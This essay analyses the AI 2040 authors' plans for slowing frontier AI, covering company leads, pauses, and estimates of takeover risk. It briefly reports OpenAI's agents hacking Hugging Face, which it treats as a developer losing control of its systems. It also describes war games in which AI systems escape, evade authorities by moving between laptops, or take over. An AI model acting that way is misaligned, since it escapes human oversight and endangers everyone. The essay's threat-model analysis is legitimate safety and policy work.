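American AI companies' leads over each other are short and hard to measure. On 11 November 2026, Epoch AI's index of model capabilities scored Anthropic's new Fable 5.2 five points above OpenAI's best model. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, that lead is worth around four months. Six days later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's next model roughly matched Fable 5.2. If Anthropic had relied on the four-month estimate and begun a pause of that length on 11 November, it would have lost its lead within a week.

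Companies make this worse by keeping stronger models internally than they release, because no company knows exactly what its rivals have. Anthropic promises to delay only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, and it may never have such evidence. METR now has access to both Anthropic and OpenAI and may know more about the gap between them than either company does, but it can't share confidential information. It might be quite valuable to let METR tell the leading company only whether a rival is within, say, three months of it.

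Companies have held back finished models before. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent seven months testing and improving it before release. Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022 but didn't release it until after ChatGPT came out. In both cases competition was much weaker, and the company kept doing research in the meantime. Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos in April 2026 similarly kept the model from most customers without slowing the company's own work. OpenAI's slowdown in August is the only clear case here of a leading developer delaying frontier training over safety, and it involved weeks rather than months.

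Even a full Plan C delay might be too short. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a few months probably wouldn't be enough to solve alignment, because a company might have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and redo some training runs. He also expects safety work to slow development throughout, so a company going at maximum speed probably couldn't build an aligned superintelligence.

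### What a public listing may change

Anthropic now also answers to public shareholders. The Associated Press reported that it sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion. If a pause cut that value by a tenth, shareholders would lose about $175 billion. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may legally weigh other interests against profit, but investors can still sell their shares. Employees with much of their wealth in stock may also be less keen on a delay than they were when they signed a petition.

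A stock market listing could help in some ways. The money makes it easier for Anthropic to go a few months without a new product. Anthropic must also tell investors about serious risks, and misleading them is more dangerous for the company than misleading readers of a blog post. But if it had to disclose a long pause, rivals would immediately learn that the leading company had stopped.

Google and Meta have been public companies for years, and their founders hold enough votes to overrule other shareholders. Zuckerberg could pause Meta's AI development even if those shareholders objected. Anthropic's safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission. Under the February policy, the trust and the board must both approve any decision to go ahead with a risky model largely because rivals are building similar ones. Plan C depends on this decision, and the trust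 has never had to make it under scrutiny from public investors.

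## The probabilities that plan authors give each tier, and how they changed

*AI 2040* rates an all-out race as the most likely outcome, but none of its authors gives it more than an even chance. In 2026, five of the six authors put the chance of Plan D at 25% to 50% and the chance of Plan A at 3% to 15%. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, one of the five, Daniel Kokotajlo, cut his estimate for Plan D by a third but moved little of that probability to Plan A.

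Each plan needs an estimate of how likely it is to happen and another of how likely an AI takeover is if the plan happens. People tend to quote the two together, but they require different kinds of knowledge. Estimating the first means predicting what presidents, legislators and executives will do, while the second depends mostly on how hard it is to align an AI system.

### Greenblatt's first estimates

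In October 2025 Greenblatt put takeover risk at 7% under Plan A, 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. On these estimates, moving from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk by 38 percentage points, or about 84%.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of where extra political will helps most. Shifting ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower total takeover risk by 3.8 points, a tenth of the 38-point gap between the two plans. The same shift from Plan E to Plan D would lower it by 3 points. So getting a small team of worried people into a company that would otherwise have almost none reduces risk about four-fifths as much as replacing Plan D with a ten-year international agreement, and it needs far less political will.

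That helps explain why Greenblatt concluded that people should put most of their effort into Plans C and D, and why he stressed the role of the companies' staff and leaders. Eliminating the remaining risk under Plan A would reduce it by only 7 percentage points, while halving the risk under Plan D would reduce it by 22.5. Preparing for Plan D is therefore the better choice unless Plan A is more than three times as likely, and none of the authors thinks it is even equally likely. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that anyone could halve the risk inside a company that barely cares about it.

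His advice is consistent with his later work on *AI 2040*, because a researcher can believe that governments should make a deal and still work to prepare for the possibility that they won't.

### The estimates of 2026

Eli Lifland, another author, wrote the supplement to *AI 2040* that compares the plans. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a Japanese consultancy, lists Lifland's estimates, which assume that somebody starts to carry out each plan in early 2029. Takeoff here means the time between AI that can do all of a company's programming and AI that could take over. The last column gives the range across Lifland, Kokotajlo, Greenblatt, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean.

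| Plan | Takeoff | Takeover risk | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 6 years | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | About 2 years with cyber sabotage only, 3 with physical attacks | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C, with domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C, company alone | About 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | About 1 year | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

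Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B, C and D. Plan S has no row because the authors count it under "other", so these numbers don't show how likely they think a shutdown is.

Plan D has the highest probability partly because the supplement splits Plan C in two. The midpoints of the two Plan C ranges add up to 31.5%, not far below Plan D's midpoint of 37.5%. Adding the midpoints for Plans A and B gives a 52% chance that someone will slow down at least a little, even though the authors describe Plan D as the default.

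The midpoints also allow a rough estimate of total takeover risk. Each line multiplies the chance of a plan by Lifland's risk within it:

- Plan A: 9% × 28% = 2.5 points
- Plan B: 11.5% × 50% = 5.8 points
- Plan C with regulation: 16.5% × 55% = 9.1 points
- Plan C by a company alone: 15% × 60% = 9 points
- Plan D: 37.5% × 75% = 28.1 points

The total is about 54.5 points. These plans cover only 89.5% of the probability, so the average risk across them is 54.5 divided by 0.895, or about 61%. More than half of that risk comes from Plan D. No single author holds exactly these views, so the 61% is not anyone's forecast, but it can be used to estimate how a change in political will would affect the risk. If ten points of probability moved from Plan D to the company-only Plan C, the average would fall to about 59%, and if they moved to Plan A instead, it would fall to about 56%.

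Even the smaller of those two gains may be overstated. The company-only Plan C lasts about a month longer than Plan D, yet Lifland puts its takeover risk 15 points lower. One extra month can hardly account for that gap. A company that is willing to slow down at all probably also spends more on safety and listens to its safety staff, which may explain most of the difference. If so, pushing a reluctant company into a one-month delay would lower the risk by much less than 15 points.

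Under Plan A, Lifland gives a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover but only a 42% chance of a great future, which leaves a 30% chance that people keep control and things still turn out worse than they could have. Kokotajlo's second-biggest worry, after loss of control, is that a few people end up with enormous power over everyone else. Plan B has a slightly lower takeover risk than Plan C with regulation but the same chance of a great future, probably because sabotage could start a war and would concentrate power in the president's hands.

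Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the most likely way for Plan A to fail is that regulators approve a dangerous AI system because they wrongly believe it is safe. This would probably happen in the first years, before regulators and the scientists advising them had learned much. His next biggest worry is that the deal collapses, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan. By then, the two countries would have far more computing power than when they signed it. He guesses that a hundredfold increase would make AI research about ten times faster, so a race that restarted in 2033 could be much more dangerous than one in 2029.

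He puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15% and compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives. He still recommends it, which shows how bad he thinks the other plans are.

### Changes of mind and changes of definition

Greenblatt now puts takeover risk at about 19% under Plan A, up from 7%, and still at about 45% under Plan D. Choosing Plan A over Plan D therefore reduces the risk by 58%, compared with 84% before. The 7% assumed a nearly ideal Plan A, while Lifland's 2026 figures are medians that allow for good and bad versions of each plan. If Greenblatt's 19% does too, it includes cases where a president signs a deal with weak inspections and appoints poor regulators. Much of the rise would then come from including these worse versions of Plan A, and only the rest, if anything, from new doubts about international agreements.

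Lifland's figures imply that moving from Plan D to Plan A would reduce the risk by 63%, from 75% to 28%. He and Greenblatt disagree a lot about how dangerous the race is, but they roughly agree on what share of the danger a deal would remove. That agreement might be useful even to a politician who distrusts their absolute numbers.

Other changes in the definitions make it risky to compare a plan's odds across the two years:

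- The company-only Plan C, once a delay of two to nine months, now lasts only about a month longer than Plan D. The half-year gained through regulation is closer to the older idea.
- Someone who expects Washington to protect its lead without sabotaging China might now give Plan B a lower probability than before.
- The supplement counts a race as Plan D only if companies spend at least 1% of their resources on safety. A company that spent less would belong under "other", in the same category as a worldwide shutdown.

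In July the authors gave 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it", slightly more than the 3–15% in the supplement. Kokotajlo named three parts of the plan that all seem unlikely: a major deal with China, rules that hold companies well below their top speed, and complete openness about AI research, which he thought was probably the least likely. The higher range probably reflects the looser wording, since a deal that slowed both the US and China but let companies keep their methods secret might count as something like Plan A.

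### Kokotajlo's revision of August 2026

The clearest change of mind came in an interview with Kokotajlo that Lawfare recorded on 3 August for its podcast *Scaling Laws*. The host, Kevin Frazier, read out Kokotajlo's revised estimates following the Hugging Face hack. Plan A had risen from 15% to 18%, and Plan D had fallen from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo did not dispute them. The plans were the same as in *AI 2040*, which had come out less than a month earlier, so a new definition can't explain the difference.

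Before the hack he considered Plan A half as likely as Plan D, and afterwards nine-tenths as likely. This change implies that he thought the new evidence was 1.8 times as likely in a world heading for Plan A as in one heading for Plan D. That is a modest ratio for the best-known case so far of an AI developer losing control of its own systems.

Of the ten percentage points he took from Plan D, he gave three to Plan A and seven to other plans. He had become more confident that the United States or its companies would change course, but only slightly more confident that they would do so with China.

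Kokotajlo also found the July petition by AI company employees very encouraging. Until recently, he said, the companies basically planned to race, but then OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed the petition. He summed up their new position as "How about not plan D?" Frazier linked the revision only to the hack, so it isn't clear how much the petition contributed. If it contributed a lot, the revision looks somewhat too large, because an endorsement commits a company to very little. On the other hand, Kokotajlo gave these figures two weeks before OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training, which is better evidence than anything he mentioned.

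After rereading the supplements in early October, Hamamoto still gave the authors' ranges as 3–15% for Plan A and 25–50% for Plan D. Kokotajlo's August figures lie outside both ranges, so the ranges evidently describe what the authors believed at launch. His original 15% was the top of the range for Plan A, which makes him the most hopeful author about a deal, or tied for it. He also speaks to the press most often, so readers who know only his number will overestimate how likely the group thinks a deal is.

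The odds an author gives each plan also depend on when they expect AI to automate AI research. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when he began writing *AI 2027*, the team's earlier forecast, and 2028 when it came out. It reached 2030 towards the end of 2025 and was back at about 2028 by August 2026. Larsen's median is 2030. If automation arrives in the middle of 2028, the president elected that November will take office too late to choose a plan, and devices for checking a deal may not be ready. Two people with the same opinion of politicians could therefore give Plan A quite different odds if one expects two more years to prepare.

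### War games and other planners

The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. Most start a few months before AI automates AI research. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the players representing the United States and China quite often, though not usually, agree suddenly to shut AI down. In most of those cases they agree too late, after an AI system has escaped or gone rogue.

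About four games ended in very similar ways. Most of the world's data centres were switched off under an international agreement, one or both governments were secretly running a small project on smuggled chips, and a rogue AI was moving between laptops to avoid the authorities. In these games, the players had enough political will for Plan S only after they lost control of an AI.

War games are weak evidence about what real governments would do, especially when the organisers wrote the scenario and many players have presumably read it. But they do show why a probability for a tier should specify a date. The US and China could be much more likely to agree to stop at some point than to agree in time, and Plan A's takeover risk is low only if they agree in time.

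About ten of the games began with the two governments already wanting something like Plan A. These went much better on average, though not always well. In one, the countries limited computing power without making research open, and made little progress on alignment. A new administration then lifted the limits and misaligned AIs took over. This sort of failure happened about twice. Ten or so games are too few to estimate the risk, but the failures fit the authors' view that a deal leaves a substantial chance of disaster.

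*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes something close to Plan S. The institute has warned about misaligned AI for many years. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². The ban would start at a hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's frontier law. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would also give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

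They say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and they give no probability that it will. They want a text ready for when world leaders take the danger seriously. They also estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between only the United States and China would hold for perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up. If they are right, a decade-long Plan A needs many more than two governments, which is a reason to prefer the lower end of its authors' range.

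Five years ago, Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood Research, thought that solving misalignment would take a fundamental new insight. He now thinks that about 40 known measures, none especially hard, would probably deal with most of it, but he has sharply lowered his estimate of how many of them the companies have the time or willingness to carry out. On that view, takeover risk depends more on political will than it used to, because the main thing missing is somebody willing to pay for the work.

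Bayesian Investor, a blog from outside this circle, also raises doubts about a deal. It argues that the hoped-for ability of powerful AI to help rival states enforce their promises to each other will still be weak when Plan A needs it, though the blog describes its predictions as low-confidence.

### An illustrative update

The numbers below are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that by the end of 2028 Congress passes and the president signs a law creating an emergency power to halt AI research inside a company, like the one in the FRONTIER Act. The starting odds are the midpoints used above. The chance of such a law under each plan is a guess.

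| Plan | Before | Chance of the law if this plan is coming | Likelihood ratio against Plan D | If the law passes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 50% | 3.3 | 15% | 6.5% |
| B | 11.5% | 40% | 2.7 | 15% | 10% |
| C, with regulation | 16.5% | 60% | 4 | 32% | 9.5% |
| C, company alone | 15% | 20% | 1.3 | 10% | 17% |
| D | 37.5% | 15% | 1 | 18% | 46% |
| Other | 10.5% | 30% | 2 | 10% | 11% |

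To get the figures for a law that passes, we multiply the second and third columns for each plan. For Plan D, this is 37.5% of 15%, or 5.6 points. The products for all the plans add up to 30.8 points, the overall chance that the law passes. Plan D's new probability is its share of that total, 5.6 out of 30.8, or 18%.

Passing the law would halve the odds of Plan D, while failure would raise them by less than a quarter, because the starting assumptions already make failure more likely than not. Someone who had been sure the law would pass should raise those odds much more if it failed.

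The law has nothing to do with China, and its passage makes Plan A more likely here only because of the guess that such a law is likely on the way to Plan A. That guess fits Kokotajlo's newer view that domestic rules should come first, but not *AI 2040* as published, in which nothing important happens domestically before the deal. If the law were only as likely under Plan A as under Plan D, its passage would lower the probability of Plan A from 9% to about 5%. So people who disagree about how a deal would happen could also disagree about whether the law's passage makes Plan A more or less likely.

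### Objections to the estimates

These probabilities come from five people who worked on the same project and spent months discussing it, so their agreement should count for less than that of five strangers. They also have some reason not to call their own recommendation hopeless, and Larsen, who led the project, previously founded a group that campaigned for AI safety laws. Still, people who wanted to oversell Plan A would be unlikely to give it only 3–15%. The estimates also vary widely, and the highest probability of a deal is five times the lowest.

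A more serious problem is that the plan authors' best predictions have been about technology. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* notes that Greenblatt was the second most accurate of 413 entrants in a contest to forecast AI in 2025, but predicting benchmark scores is quite different from predicting a Senate vote or a decision by Xi Jinping.

Kokotajlo largely accepts this. He told 80,000 Hours that he doesn't think anybody really knows what will be politically feasible. In his view, people in Washington know what is possible now but are bad at judging what will be possible in a few years. For a decade or more, almost everyone he knew expected the public to worry about jobs and ignore superintelligence. Instead, a significant share of Americans fear an AI takeover, and hardly anyone foresaw the anger about data centres' use of water. These failed predictions are a good reason to distrust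 confident claims that a deal is impossible, and equally to avoid reading much into the difference between 15% and 18%.

The authors could build a better record by forecasting smaller political events that could happen before 2029. For example, they could give odds that Congress will grant an emergency power by a certain date, or that an American data centre will admit a foreign inspector. A few dozen such forecasts would show whether their judgment about politics is as good as their judgment about AI.

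Some advocates object that the framework treats political will as fixed, though people can change it. If a few hundred officials and executives decide how much political will there is, the chance of Plan A depends partly on who talks to them, and a low estimate of that chance may discourage people from trying to raise it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement similarly argued that people should mostly plan for the unlikely cases in which political will appears quickly, because those are among the few in which humanity survives.

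The authors don't really treat political will as fixed, since they published the scenario to change it, and a forecast can allow for the effects of future campaigns. But a probability doesn't show campaigners or donors how much difference more work would make. On Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers takeover risk by about half a percentage point. Nobody has estimated how much work that shift would take.

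The takeover risks are also much higher than many experts would estimate. Scher and colleagues report that many put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. If takeover risk under Plan D were 10%, and Plan A removed the same 58% of it, the deal would lower the risk by about 6 percentage points instead of the 26 implied by Greenblatt's figures. Some people would no longer think the deal worth a decade's delay. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

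This disagreement also affects how likely each tier is. A president who thinks the risk is 10% will be much less willing to give up the American lead than one who thinks it is 75%. Better evidence about alignment could therefore raise or lower political will more than any campaign.

The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that how fast AI changes society will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on AI's capabilities. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's risks. A ranking based on who slows down and for how long would not count a government's work to prepare its hospitals and power grids for AI-assisted attacks.

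The two camps overlap more than this suggests, because Plan A also includes heavy spending on protecting the world against terrorists who use AI. They disagree mainly about what happens once AI can do AI research. Kapoor and his colleagues take that possibility seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. If it doesn't, or if superintelligence takes decades, resilience may well be the better investment and the odds of each tier matter much less. But if superintelligence takes a year, as Lifland expects under Plan D, and is misaligned, stronger hospitals and power grids would be little help.
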